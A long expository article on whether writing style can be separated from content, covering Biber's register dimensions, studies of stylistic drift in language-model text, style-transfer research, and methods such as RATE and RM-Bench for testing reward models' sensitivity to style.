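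Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a laptop keeps overheating. A chatty answer, 50 words long, might be:

> I think your fan's full of dust. That can make a laptop very hot. You could try compressed air, but you should switch the laptop off first. If that doesn't help, I'd take it to a repair shop, because it might be the battery, and you shouldn't open that yourself.

A formal answer of the same length could give nearly the same advice:

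> Dust in the fan is the probable cause of the high temperature of the laptop. Treatment with compressed air, after shutdown of the laptop, may be sufficient. In the absence of any change, inspection at a repair shop is advisable, as the battery may be defective and requires professional attention.

A full Dimension 1 score uses 28 features, but the table uses only eight, with rates per 100 words. The averages and standard deviations are invented stand-ins for those of a large collection of equally short chatbot answers.

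| Feature | Average (standard deviation) | Chatty rate | Chatty z | Formal rate | Formal z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person pronouns | 2 (2) | 8 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Contractions | 2 (2) | 8 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| First-person pronouns | 2 (2) | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| General hedges | 1 (1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Amplifiers | 1 (1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Possibility modals | 2 (2) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Nouns (subtracted) | 22 (4) | 18 | −1 | 26 | 1 |
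| Prepositions (subtracted) | 10 (4) | 4 | −1.5 | 18 | 2 |

The chatty answer's positive features add up to 10 and its negative ones to −2.5, so it scores 10 − (−2.5) = 12.5. The formal answer scores −4 − 3 = −7. "Treatment", "inspection" and "attention" do not count as nouns here because they are nominalisations, which belong to Dimension 3.

Both answers express doubt about the cause, but only the chatty one's "maybe" raises its score. The formal answer uses "probable", which isn't on any of Biber's lists of hedges. In a full analysis, "probable" would count as an attributive adjective and lower the score.

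Fifty words are too few for a real measurement. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), who use Biber's features to study model text in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, cut their texts at about 400 words, the length from which they consider the counts stable. But the example shows how little one edit changes. If an editor spells out all four contractions in the chatty answer, its score falls from 12.5 to 8.5, ignoring the slight change in length. Also deleting "maybe" lowers the score to 6.5, but readers would still recognise the answer as the chatty one.

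### Features that serve the situation and features that reflect preference

In their textbook *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and the linguist Susan Conrad distinguish two reasons why a feature may be common in a set of texts. A register feature is common because the situation calls for it. People on the telephone say "you" a lot because they are addressing somebody, and recipes are full of imperatives because they tell the reader what to do. A style feature is common because an author, or the writers of a period, prefer it. Two novelists writing the same kind of scene for the same readers may differ greatly in sentence length.

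Counts alone cannot show whether a feature belongs to a register or is a writer's habit. An analyst also has to consider who is addressing whom, for what purpose, and with how much time to plan. If a chatbot uses "you" in instructions but avoids it in an encyclopaedia entry, the pronoun is a register feature. A construction that the same chatbot overuses in stories, news reports and instructions is more likely to be a habit.

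Biber and Conrad's distinction between register and style is more useful to a developer than a single list of spurious features. A reward model that ignored register features would not penalize a legal notice for sounding like a text message. Style features in their narrow sense are better candidates for debiasing, because a writer could replace them without making the text less suited to its situation. Whether a reward should respect users' stylistic preferences is a separate question.

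### What the counts find in text from language models

Several teams have used Biber's features to compare human writing with the output of language models. Some also compare base models, trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. That further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the comparison gives some idea of how rewards affect style.

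In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), Alex Reinhart and colleagues had models continue passages of human text. As Nieth and colleagues report, the base version of Llama was much closer to the human writing than the instruction-tuned version. Reinhart and colleagues also found that models overuse constructions such as present participle clauses (", bouncing off the glass walls") and nominalisations.

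Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with 16 models and two languages. They took texts from a varied corpus of British English and one of Czech, gave each model the first 500 words, and compared its continuation with the human author's own. Human texts also drift, so the team measured the difference between the two halves of each original as a baseline. On Dimension 1, the second halves of the English texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first halves. The shift reported for each model is

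b = average difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between human halves

The shifts on all dimensions can be combined into one overall distance. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 had the smallest distance from the human texts, comparable to that between the two halves of the originals. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, and many of these outputs had nearly the same scores (about −30 on Dimension 1 and 7.5 on Dimension 4) regardless of the original. Most models moved English texts from involved towards informational production. They also shifted strongly on Dimension 3, which Milička and colleagues interpret as a move towards explicit reference. However, their table reverses Biber's two poles for this dimension, so the direction of the shift is less clear than its size.

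The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a reward. The base models continued the text without an instruction, while the instruction-tuned models needed one to continue it "in the same manner and style". Instruction tuning also includes imitation of example answers, which can change a model's style without any reward model. And an instruction can evidently shift style a good deal without any training. With ChatGPT's long standard prompt in place of the short instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction.

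The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall distance of nearly 40, only slightly below those of the worst models in English. English dominates most models' training data, which may well explain much of the gap. But the distances are not quite on the same scale, because the Czech analysis has eight dimensions, drawn from 137 features, while the English one has six, and distances tend to grow with the number of dimensions. They are also divided by a standard error, so they depend on the number of texts analyzed. A distance of 40 is therefore better evidence that the shift is real than that readers would find it enormous.

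The Czech dimensions also have their own interpretations, such as "attitudinal versus factual". Features that vary together in English may not do so in another language, so a correction designed around groups of features found in English might fail in other languages.

Nieth and colleagues asked whether models can write in the right register when they have no human passage to continue. They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Apertus, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on five registers: spoken conversation, introductions to research papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news. Each prompt described a situation, such as the speakers and topics of a conversation, but contained none of the original text. For each register and model, they compared 600 human texts with 600 generated ones.

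Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), treats every text as a point in a space with one axis for each of the 67 features. In words, it is

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between a human text and a model text

"Similarity" here falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. With enough texts, MMD² approaches zero only if the two collections have the same distribution of features, including how those features combine. Two samples of human texts from the same register rarely had an MMD² above about 0.0025. Every model exceeded that value in every register, even when shown up to three human examples.

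Which model was most human-like depended on the register. Qwen models were closest to humans on conversation, stories and news, and Apertus was closest on research papers and wikiHow. Conversation was the hardest register relative to the human baseline, and all seven models wrote dialogue that was less involved than real conversation.

The generated texts had more present participle clauses, nominalisations and attributive adjectives than the human texts in every register, except in the Qwen models' short stories. For example, Gemma 12B's opening to a story about a Jeep that turns up in a rooftop office had ten attributive adjectives, while the human opening had two. By Biber and Conrad's distinction, these patterns look more like style features than responses to a situation.

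Models from the same family also clustered together in Nieth's results, as expected if each developer's training produces a recognisable style. Milička and colleagues found that models from one company usually did not cluster. The studies may not conflict, since Nieth compared two sizes of closely related models, while Milička and colleagues covered several generations of products, and a company's style seems to change between releases.

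### Why suppressing one feature may not be enough

If features of style vary together, a reward model that learns to ignore one can still use the others. In the simplest factor model, where two features depend on a single factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Contractions have a loading of 0.90 and second-person pronouns 0.86, which implies a correlation of about 0.77.

Let c stand for an answer's standardised rate of contractions and y for its rate of second-person pronouns. Suppose that a developer has debiased a reward model so that contractions have no direct effect, but it still rewards "you":

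score = y

Spelling out the contractions in an answer does not change this score, so the model passes a test with edited pairs. But across ordinary answers, the score correlates with contractions at 0.77. A system that generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring ones will still select texts full of "don't" and "it's", because those texts also contain "you".

The developer might instead require the score to have no correlation with contractions. One formula that achieves this is

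score = y − 0.77c

But now the model penalises contractions directly. If two answers differ only in that one says "do not" and the other says "don't", the first gets the higher score. With these two features, the only way to satisfy both requirements is to ignore the pronouns as well. With a larger group of features, the developer would have to make the score ignore everything they have in common, some of which may be useful. For example, users who ask for instructions probably want an answer that addresses them directly.

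The problem is less serious for hedges. General hedges and amplifiers have an expected correlation of only about 0.32 (0.58 × 0.56). The square of a feature's loading is approximately the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, so the factor accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in contractions but only 34 per cent in general hedges. Most of the variation in hedging therefore has little to do with how involved a text is, and a correction aimed at hedges would affect the other features less than one aimed at contractions.

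A more basic objection is that correlations in a corpus show only which features people tend to use together, and people can depart from their habits. An editor can take the contractions out of a chatty answer and leave every "you" in place. Biber's own registers include unusual mixtures. Spontaneous speeches, for example, are fairly involved, like conversation, but make more explicit reference than conversation does. So the dimensions cannot show that any feature is inseparable from another. Only editing can test that, including experiments in which register analysis guides the rewriting.

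The objection is right that a writer can vary these features separately, but it has less force against the worry about training, because most preference pairs consist of answers that nobody has edited in this way. The features occur together in those pairs, so a reward model may respond to a chatty style as a whole.

The right amount of a feature also depends on the prompt. Nieth's models used more ordinary nouns than human writers in conversation, stories and wikiHow articles, but fewer in research papers. A fixed penalty on nouns would therefore make the first three more like human writing and the research papers less like it. The team also trained a simple classifier to tell human from generated texts using Biber's features. It was right 88.1 per cent of the time when trained on all registers together, and between 92 and 98.8 per cent when trained on one register at a time. The signs of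 machine writing are partly specific to the register, so a correction that ignores the prompt will miss some of them.

A reward need not favour whatever is closest to human averages. Real conversation is full of false starts, and few users want them in an answer about a laptop. Biber's 23 registers also didn't include a chatbot's reply to a stranger's question, which has something in common with a letter, a manual and a conversation. Developers therefore have no obvious human corpus to use as a guide to how many hedges or pronouns such a reply should contain.

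### What the counts leave out

These studies hardly capture length and layout, two of the features that reward models are best known for favouring. The method uses rates, which removes length, and Nieth and colleagues also cut every text to about the same size. They replaced line breaks and indentation with single spaces before counting, which turns a list into a paragraph. Longer inventories exist, such as the 96 features in a toolkit that *Neurobiber* (2025) introduces, but adding grammatical features does not recover deleted line breaks.

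The counts also include what most people would call substance. "Not" is one of Biber's features, with a loading of 0.78 on Dimension 1, because people use it more in conversation than in official documents. Past tense, "if" and "must" are on the list too. Like the negation that Joshi and colleagues studied, these are often necessary features, so a reward model should not become invariant to all 67. The dimensions describe well how texts vary with their situation, but they do not isolate a part of language that is free of content.

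These scores do not measure truth or relevance. Milička and colleagues told their instruction-tuned models that the continuation did not need to be factually correct, which was reasonable for a study of style. Nieth and colleagues warn that the texts closest to human writing may still be factually wrong. If an editor replaced "compressed air" with "warm water" in the formal answer about the laptop, the answer would still score −7, because both phrases consist of an adjective and a noun. A user who followed the edited answer would probably ruin the computer.

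## Rewriting experiments: changing the style of a text while keeping its content

Rewriting a text tests separability more directly than counting its features, and computer scientists have been automating such rewriting for years in work on style transfer. Early systems tried to separate style from content in their internal representations before rewriting the text.

### A code for style and a code for content

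The usual tool in the late 2010s was an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the sentence from the list. If some of the numbers encoded only style and the rest only content, an engineer could replace the style numbers and decode the same content in a new style.

In *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2019) built a system that encodes a short customer review as two codes, one for style and one for content. They treated sentiment as the style and gave it 8 numbers, leaving 128 for the content. They trained one classifier to predict the sentiment from the style code and another, the adversary, to predict it from the content code. They also trained the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible. A similar pair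 of goals kept content in the content code and out of the style code. They found "content" hard to define, so they approximated it by the words of the sentence, excluding sentiment words and very common ones such as "the". To turn a positive review into a negative one, the system kept the content code, replaced the style code with the average style code of negative reviews, and decoded the result.

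John and colleagues concluded that style and content were "indeed disentangled". On Yelp reviews, a classifier could identify the sentiment from the style code 97.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy from the content code was 65.8 or 69.7 per cent, depending on the type of autoencoder, compared with 60.2 per cent for always guessing the more common label. The separation was less clean on Amazon reviews, where accuracy from the content code was 67.5 or 69.3 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent for guessing.

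Rewriting the sentences also changed more than their sentiment. A restaurant that was "romantic and quiet" became "awkward and quite crowded", and a complaint about a bed of lettuce with Italian meats became praise for a beautiful setting and "german flavors". Human judges rated the better version of the system 3.73 out of 5 for preserving content.

### Why fooling one adversary does not prove removal

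Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, tested whether an adversary removes sentiment from a content code. They used a different system with a slightly earlier design and varied how much weight training put on defeating the adversary. They then trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the codes the trained system produced.

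| Weight on defeating the adversary | Adversary's accuracy | Fresh classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.45% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.63% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.75% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.89% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the adversary did little better than chance, but the fresh classifier was still right 85.2 per cent of the time. A classifier that read the original sentences scored 97.7 per cent, so most of the information about sentiment had survived in the code that was meant to exclude it.

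The adversary fails because the encoder's code keeps changing while the adversary learns to read it. For example, the encoder might record praise as a positive value in the fifth number of its code. Once the adversary learns to use that number, training moves the information to the ninth number or flips its sign, and the adversary has to adapt again. Training also favours hiding the sentiment over discarding it, because the decoder can rebuild a word like "delicious" more easily if some trace of the praise remains. A new classifier can detect the sentiment more easily because the code no longer changes while the classifier learns.

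Subramanian and colleagues point out that a single successful classifier proves the information is there, but a classifier can fail either because the information is gone or because the classifier is weak or badly trained. John's 65.8 per cent is therefore a minimum for what can be recovered from the content code. The same caution applies to developers who use adversaries to remove style from a reward model.

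Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposing Textual Information For Style Transfer*, replied that the result depends on the architecture. Their most successful designs fed each rewritten sentence back into the encoder and penalised any change in its content code. Newly trained classifiers found less sentiment in these codes, though still more than chance, and the rewrites were closer to ones that people had written. Yamshchikov and colleagues attributed part of the remaining sentiment to vocabulary, because words like "delicious" and "friendly" express praise but also indicate the subject, taste in one case and service in the other. They added that a representation could in theory separate the sentiment of such words from their subject.

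Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, worked out conditions under which this is possible. In their model the content c limits the choice of style words, so that praise of food tends to use "tasty" and praise of a film "thrilling":

style = g(s̃, c), where s̃ is the part of the style that does not depend on the content

They prove that both content and style can be recovered if, among other conditions, each style variable affects less of the text than each content variable, and each affects some part of the text that the other doesn't. These conditions are plausible for tense, which mainly affects verbs, but less so for length or a thorough change of tone, which can alter every sentence. The proof also assumes that a content variable and a style variable jointly produced the texts, so it can't establish that real texts have two such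 parts.

Subramanian and colleagues built a system that rewrites a sentence with a new attribute and then learns to turn its own output back into the original, instead of encoding style and content separately. It produced better rewrites than systems with separate codes, but it could still change the subject. For example, it turned an annoyed post about getting a speeding ticket outside work into a "relaxed" post about a haircut and a foot massage. The team defines content as anything in the text that does not depend on the attribute. If the annoyance depends on the ticket, then by this definition the system could replace the ticket without changing the content.

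### Judging whether the content survived

Prompted language models have largely replaced these systems, and anyone can now ask one to make an email more polite. It is still hard to check that the rewrite keeps the email's content. The usual method is to measure how similar the rewrite is to the source. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts short runs of words that two texts share. Embedding measures turn each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then compare the lists.

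Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, explain that such scores suit the task badly because they do not separate changes of style from mistakes in the content. The scores fall as the style shifts, even if every claim survives. A program can get a perfect score by returning the text unchanged. In John's comparison of systems on Yelp reviews, the one with the highest similarity score (0.959) reversed the sentiment in only 18.2 per cent of cases, and about a quarter of its outputs were exact copies of the original.

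Pauli and colleagues argue that a measure of content has to account for the change the user requested. To test this, they built a set of 500 samples, each with a source sentence and two rewrites. One rewrite changes the style strongly but keeps the content, while the other stays closer to the original wording but contains a deliberate error. They made 100 samples by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4o-mini. In one handmade sample, the task is to make "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" more positive. The good rewrite describes the "Great Presidents" strengthening "important ties over lunch". The bad one says that China's president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady, but it shares more words with the source.

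Three people rated every sample. Their agreement on content preservation was 0.768 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so people can make this judgement fairly consistently. Many similarity measures did not correlate with the human ratings on this set, although they had done reasonably well on older data.

Pauli and colleagues also propose a measure that takes the requested style into account:

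C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

The sum runs over the n tokens (words or pieces of words) of the rewrite. The three values of p are the probabilities that a language model assigns to a token when told to rewrite the source in the requested style, to paraphrase it, or to repeat it. A token whose highest probability is 0.5 contributes −0.69, and one whose highest is 0.001 contributes −6.9. "First lady" should be improbable under all three instructions and so lower the score, while "Great" is more probable when the model is told to be positive.

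When content is judged relative to the request, preserving it doesn't guarantee that two answers deserve the same score for substance. The original headline does not say that any ties grew stronger, so by Frege's test the good rewrite makes a new claim. It passes because the user wanted a positive slant. By the same reasoning, a rewrite that deletes "may" from "the drug may work" could pass if the user had asked for a more confident tone.

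In older datasets where people rated rewrites for both style change and content preservation, the relationship between the two ratings depended on the attribute being changed. The ratings usually rose together, with a correlation of 0.387 for formality and 0.709 in one set of simplified texts, but for sentiment the correlation was −0.342. Pauli and colleagues suggest that good rewriters tend to do well on both, which raises the correlation, while large changes of style damage content, which lowers it.

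The damage is unsurprisingly greatest for sentiment, since a restaurant review is mostly about whether the food was good. Pauli and colleagues note that linguists would not count sentiment as style. The early failures to separate "style" from content mostly involved sentiment, so they provide little evidence about formality or layout.

### Rewriting with register analysis

Formality is a fairer test, and it offers the strongest case for separability. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, gave a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, a text to rewrite and an example of the desired style. Their prompts told the model to describe the example using Biber's register analysis, then use that description to guide the rewrite. One version also told it to contrast the example with the text to be rewritten.

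The table gives results for turning informal posts about entertainment and music into formal ones. The meaning score, from 0 to 1, estimates how far two texts imply each other.

| Rewriter | Judged formal by a classifier | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|
| None (unchanged originals) | 6.4% | 0.868 |
| Model with a one-line request to imitate the example | 47.6% | 0.378 |
| Model with an earlier method, using free descriptions of style | 55.4% | 0.280 |
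| Model with register analysis and contrast | 88.6% | 0.554 |
| People | 92.1% | 0.877 |

The human rewriters made the posts formal without measurable loss of meaning. They lost very little when rewriting from formal to informal (0.787, against 0.802 for unchanged originals). Register analysis improved both the model's formality and its meaning score, so much of the earlier loss had come from the prompts. The model was still well short of the human standard.

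Part of the improvement may come from a narrower idea of style. For Reddit posts, the earlier method most often described the target style as "sarcastic", "informal" and "humorous", while register analysis most often described it as "informal", "conversational" and "colloquial". A writer can make a sentence colloquial by changing a few words, but making it sarcastic means changing its attitude to the subject. When the source was a post about a club's refusal to sell a footballer, the register-based rewrites kept the main points, while the earlier method added that the player was the team's "bread and butter".

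Medical texts were harder to rewrite. Yang and Carpuat used plain-language summaries of research abstracts as the target style. The version with contrast lowered the reading level from a US school grade of 12.8 to 11.5, about the same as the human summaries. Without contrast, the model tended to label the summaries "technical", which they are by everyday standards, and its rewrites, at grade 14.6, were harder to read than the abstracts. The content test counted words shared with a human summary, so it could easily miss a lost warning or a wrong dose.

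### Asking for one style and getting several

A rewriter that keeps every claim may still change styles it wasn't asked to change. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected style instructions from 125 papers on chatbots and kept 13 common ones, including "friendly", "professional", "expert" and "curious". Eight language models then answered messages with and without an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response."

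To control for length, the team had each model answer each message five times with no length limit, then used the average word count as the target for every later answer to that message. Another language model compared each styled answer with a neutral one and chose which showed more of a given quality, such as professionalism. A win rate of 50 per cent means the instruction had no effect on that quality.

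The 13 instructions give 156 ordered pairs of a requested style and an unrequested one. Across all models and two kinds of conversation, the win rate for the unrequested style differed from 50 per cent by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Some of these shifts are unsurprising, such as friendly answers seeming more caring, but the similarity between the names of the two styles explained only 12.9 per cent of the variation. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made the answers of six of the eight models significantly less professional.

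The effects also depended on which style was requested. Asking for a helpful style made everyday answers more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing style made them less helpful. Correlations in a corpus could not have shown this difference, because a correlation is the same in both directions.

Cho and colleagues tried to repair one side effect per model in each kind of conversation. The table shows the average change in win rate, in percentage points.

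| Repair | Affected style | Requested style |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for both, as in "friendly but professional" | +28.5 | −13.5 |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | +19.2 | −21.9 |
| Fine-tuning on repaired answers | +26.6 | −22.1 |
| DPO, with repaired answers as the preferred ones | +29.8 | −26.9 |

The first row covers all eight models, and the other rows cover only the six with public weights. Every method weakened the requested style on average, though not in every case. One model became less efficient when asked to be "expert", but asking it to be both expert and efficient made it more efficient without reducing its expertise.

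These results show that styles are entangled with one another, but not that style is entangled with content, because the models wrote new answers instead of rewriting old ones and the judge never checked whether two answers made the same claims. A closer look at two cases suggests that content varied too, since friendly answers added reassurance and offers of help, while expert answers added mechanisms, alternatives and unusual cases. Some of the 13 instructions, such as "informative", clearly require different content. If a reward model tested on restyled answers scores the friendly version higher, the cause may therefore be its warmth, its lower formality or the extra offer of help.

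### Polished texts and altered arguments

Two studies of language models as editors seem to disagree about whether a model can improve a text's style without changing its meaning. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that models preserve meaning. They had three models rewrite stories, research abstracts, speeches and other texts, with prompts such as "Rephrase the following text" or a request to polish the text without changing its meaning. When they compared embeddings of the originals and rewrites, 87 per cent of the similarity scores were above 0.95.

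In most conditions, the texts became more alike in complexity, and classifiers became worse at guessing an author's age or politics from the writing. Taken at face value, the study is good evidence that style can be separated from content, since rewriting weakened the writer's style but kept the content.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave three language models the same first drafts and comments, with instructions ranging from a general request for revision to "Revise this essay for grammar." The models' versions differed more from the drafts than the students' own revisions did, and they shifted in a common direction.

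One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. The sentence contained no grammatical error, but when Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition under which the country would be ready.

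The instructions explain part of the disagreement. The experts' comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model given both the comments and a request to correct grammar had conflicting instructions. On one embedding measure, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, but by 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini with them. The paper also reports large shifts from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for these was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits only the length. On a second embedding measure, again without comments, that prompt moved GPT-5-mini's versions by 0.240, compared with 0.051 for the grammar prompt. When the request was narrow, the average change was small, much as Sourati's results would suggest.

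The other part of the explanation is that embeddings measure content imprecisely in both studies. Pauli's criticism applies to Abdulhai's shifts, some of which must reflect style, since even the "minimal" rewrites used at least 40 per cent more adjectives than the drafts. It also applies to Sourati's high scores. A long text that reverses one comparison keeps its topic and most of its words, so an essay could score above 0.95 and still reach a different conclusion.

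Sourati and colleagues did add a small human check. Four of them compared 20 pairs of Reddit stories and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3, where 3 means that the information differs only in minor ways. But small changes in wording matter less in a story than in an argument. Changing a leather strap's "dull creak" to a "faint squeak" doesn't affect the plot, whereas removing "perhaps" from an argument changes how strongly its author is committed to the conclusion. The high scores are convincing evidence that polished texts keep their topic and main events. Abdulhai's examples are better evidence of what happens to individual claims, though examples can't show how often such changes occur.

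### Whether the fault lies in the rewriter or the language

Some rewrites fail in ways that a careful person could have avoided. In the student's essay, the best edit for grammar was to leave the sentence alone. The human results on formality also suggest that the failures were avoidable. A writer can make a chatty post formal without changing its claims, so the models' low meaning scores reflect the limits of the models or their prompts. Better rewriters should reduce this kind of failure.

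An editor cannot change the sentiment of a review while keeping its content. If a review says the desserts were bland, the editor can make it positive only by removing that claim or adding praise for something else, and either edit changes the content. A better model would write more fluently but would still have to make one of these changes.

It is harder to tell whether Cho's side effects come from the rewriter or from the styles themselves. When asking for both styles restored professionalism to friendly answers, words such as "wonderful" and "great" tended to disappear, and the judge then found the answers less friendly. These words seem to signal both warmth and informality, and even a better rewriter could not make a reader take "wonderful" in only one of those ways. It could, however, look for other signals of warmth, as people do when they write a formal but warm letter of condolence.

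The length limit may also cause some of the conflict. In everyday conversation, one model became less informative when asked to be curious, presumably because its questions left less room for facts. All four repairs made its answers less curious, lowering the win rate from 87 per cent to at most 67 per cent. A longer answer could have included both the questions and the facts, but then the experiment would no longer have held length constant.

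## Tests of reward models with restyled answers

Rewriting is also the usual way to test how a reward model treats style. To find out whether it rewards cheerfulness, for example, a tester can have a language model make an answer more cheerful, then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. If the language model also corrects the spelling, the difference in scores reflects both changes.

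### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain in *RATE* why it can mislead to compare the average scores of existing cheerful and gloomy answers instead of rewriting answers to change their tone. If the gloomy answers happen to contain more typing errors, a reward model that penalises only the errors will appear to penalise gloom.

Comparing each answer with its own rewrite keeps the topic fixed but introduces changes the rewriter wasn't asked to make. GPT-4o, which the team used, tends to correct typing errors even when instructed to change nothing else. An original full of errors then differs from its rewrite in spelling as well as in cheerfulness. The team therefore rewrites the rewrite to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Both have corrected spelling, so spelling can't affect the difference between their scores.

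Let r be the reward model's score, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y, where w is 1 if the rewrite should have the attribute and 0 if it should not. For an answer that already has the attribute, the estimated effect is

effect = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

For an answer that lacks it, the estimate is

effect = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Each formula subtracts the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it. The average over all answers is the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, or RATE.

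To check the method, the team chose an attribute that should make no difference to a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. The table has two of their reviews as worked examples, the first with errors in 30 per cent of its words.

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Effect of a vowel, one rewrite | Effect of a vowel, RATE |
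|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with "It wsa great" | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with "My girlfriend" | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

With only one rewrite, an initial vowel seems to lower the first review's score by two points, but the drop is actually due to the spelling. Off-target changes can also affect content. To make the second review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite has "My ex-girlfriend". The relationship has ended in both rewrites, so this change cancels as well.

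Across all the reviews, the estimates from sorting and from single rewrites fell further below zero as Reber and colleagues added more errors, while RATE's estimates stayed close to zero. They then applied RATE to three real reward models. Sorting the answers gave much larger length effects than RATE did, and they suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from biased measurement. They also found that the model Park and colleagues had trained to resist length bias improved on its predecessor less than it first appeared to.

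An example from the RATE paper shows how large the correction can be. A short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, the lengthened version scored 0.174, and the version shortened again scored 0.163. A single rewrite therefore gives a length effect of 0.040, while RATE gives 0.010. The shortened version improves on the original, with tidier capitals and an added remark that the drives suit compact devices. The 0.029 points that survived the shortening are therefore not an effect of length, and RATE correctly excludes them, but it can't show whether they came from the capitals or the remark.

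### What the cancellation assumes

The proof that RATE is correct on average sorts an answer's attributes into the target, the attributes that the rewriter never touches (such as the topic), and the attributes that it may disturb (such as spelling). It then makes two assumptions. One is that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to correct the spelling when it removes cheerfulness as when it adds it. The other is that, for a given prompt, the reward is additive:

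r = f(target, untouched attributes) + g(disturbed attributes)

If both hold, g has the same average in the two rewrites, and subtraction removes it.

The assumption about direction is plausible for spelling but fails when a change of style also introduces a claim. One answer in the study lists what a degree in criminal justice can offer. To make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree was "unable to" offer these things. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. RATE records the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment. But only the negative version contains the false claim, so the second rewrite cannot cancel its effect, and a good reward model should penalize it.

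Other answers had no sentiment to reverse. The round trip turned a question about whether a user wanted to fold clothes to the same size into one about folding them to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues look for such cases by reading samples, and they concede that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

The additivity assumption can cause errors even when the rewriter changes the target attribute perfectly. Suppose a reward model gives a point for headings only in long answers, which is sensible because short answers don't need them. Without headings, a long answer scores 0.5 more than a short one. If the rewriter always adds headings, RATE will compare a long answer with headings to a short answer with headings and estimate the effect of length as 1.5.

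This assumption is the bigger problem of the two for deciding whether style and substance can be separated. When the target is something substantive, such as helpfulness, and the rewriter also changes the wording, the equation treats the score as the sum of a substance part and a style part, with neither changing the effect of the other. A tester who uses RATE therefore assumes a form of separability from the start. If the two parts are separate, the result can show how strongly the score depends on helpfulness, but it is not evidence that they are separate.

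The experiment with vowels can't settle this, because nobody would expect an initial vowel to change how much a misspelling matters. In a more reassuring experiment, RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness stayed nearly constant as the team made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The two assumptions are also sufficient but not necessary, so an estimate may be accurate even when they fail. The risk of error is greatest for attributes that affect each other's value to the reader, such as confidence and accuracy.

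### Correct answers in a plain style, wrong ones in a rich style

Other tests set style against correctness to see which determines the score. For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For general knowledge, they had GPT-4o insert an error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. One inserted error is the claim that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement rather than superposition. For mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong. For safety, the "correct" answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming.

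RM-Bench includes three versions of each answer: GPT-4o's original, which is detailed and has Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type; a detailed version in plain text; and a concise version. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which RM-Bench divides into three splits.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
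|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

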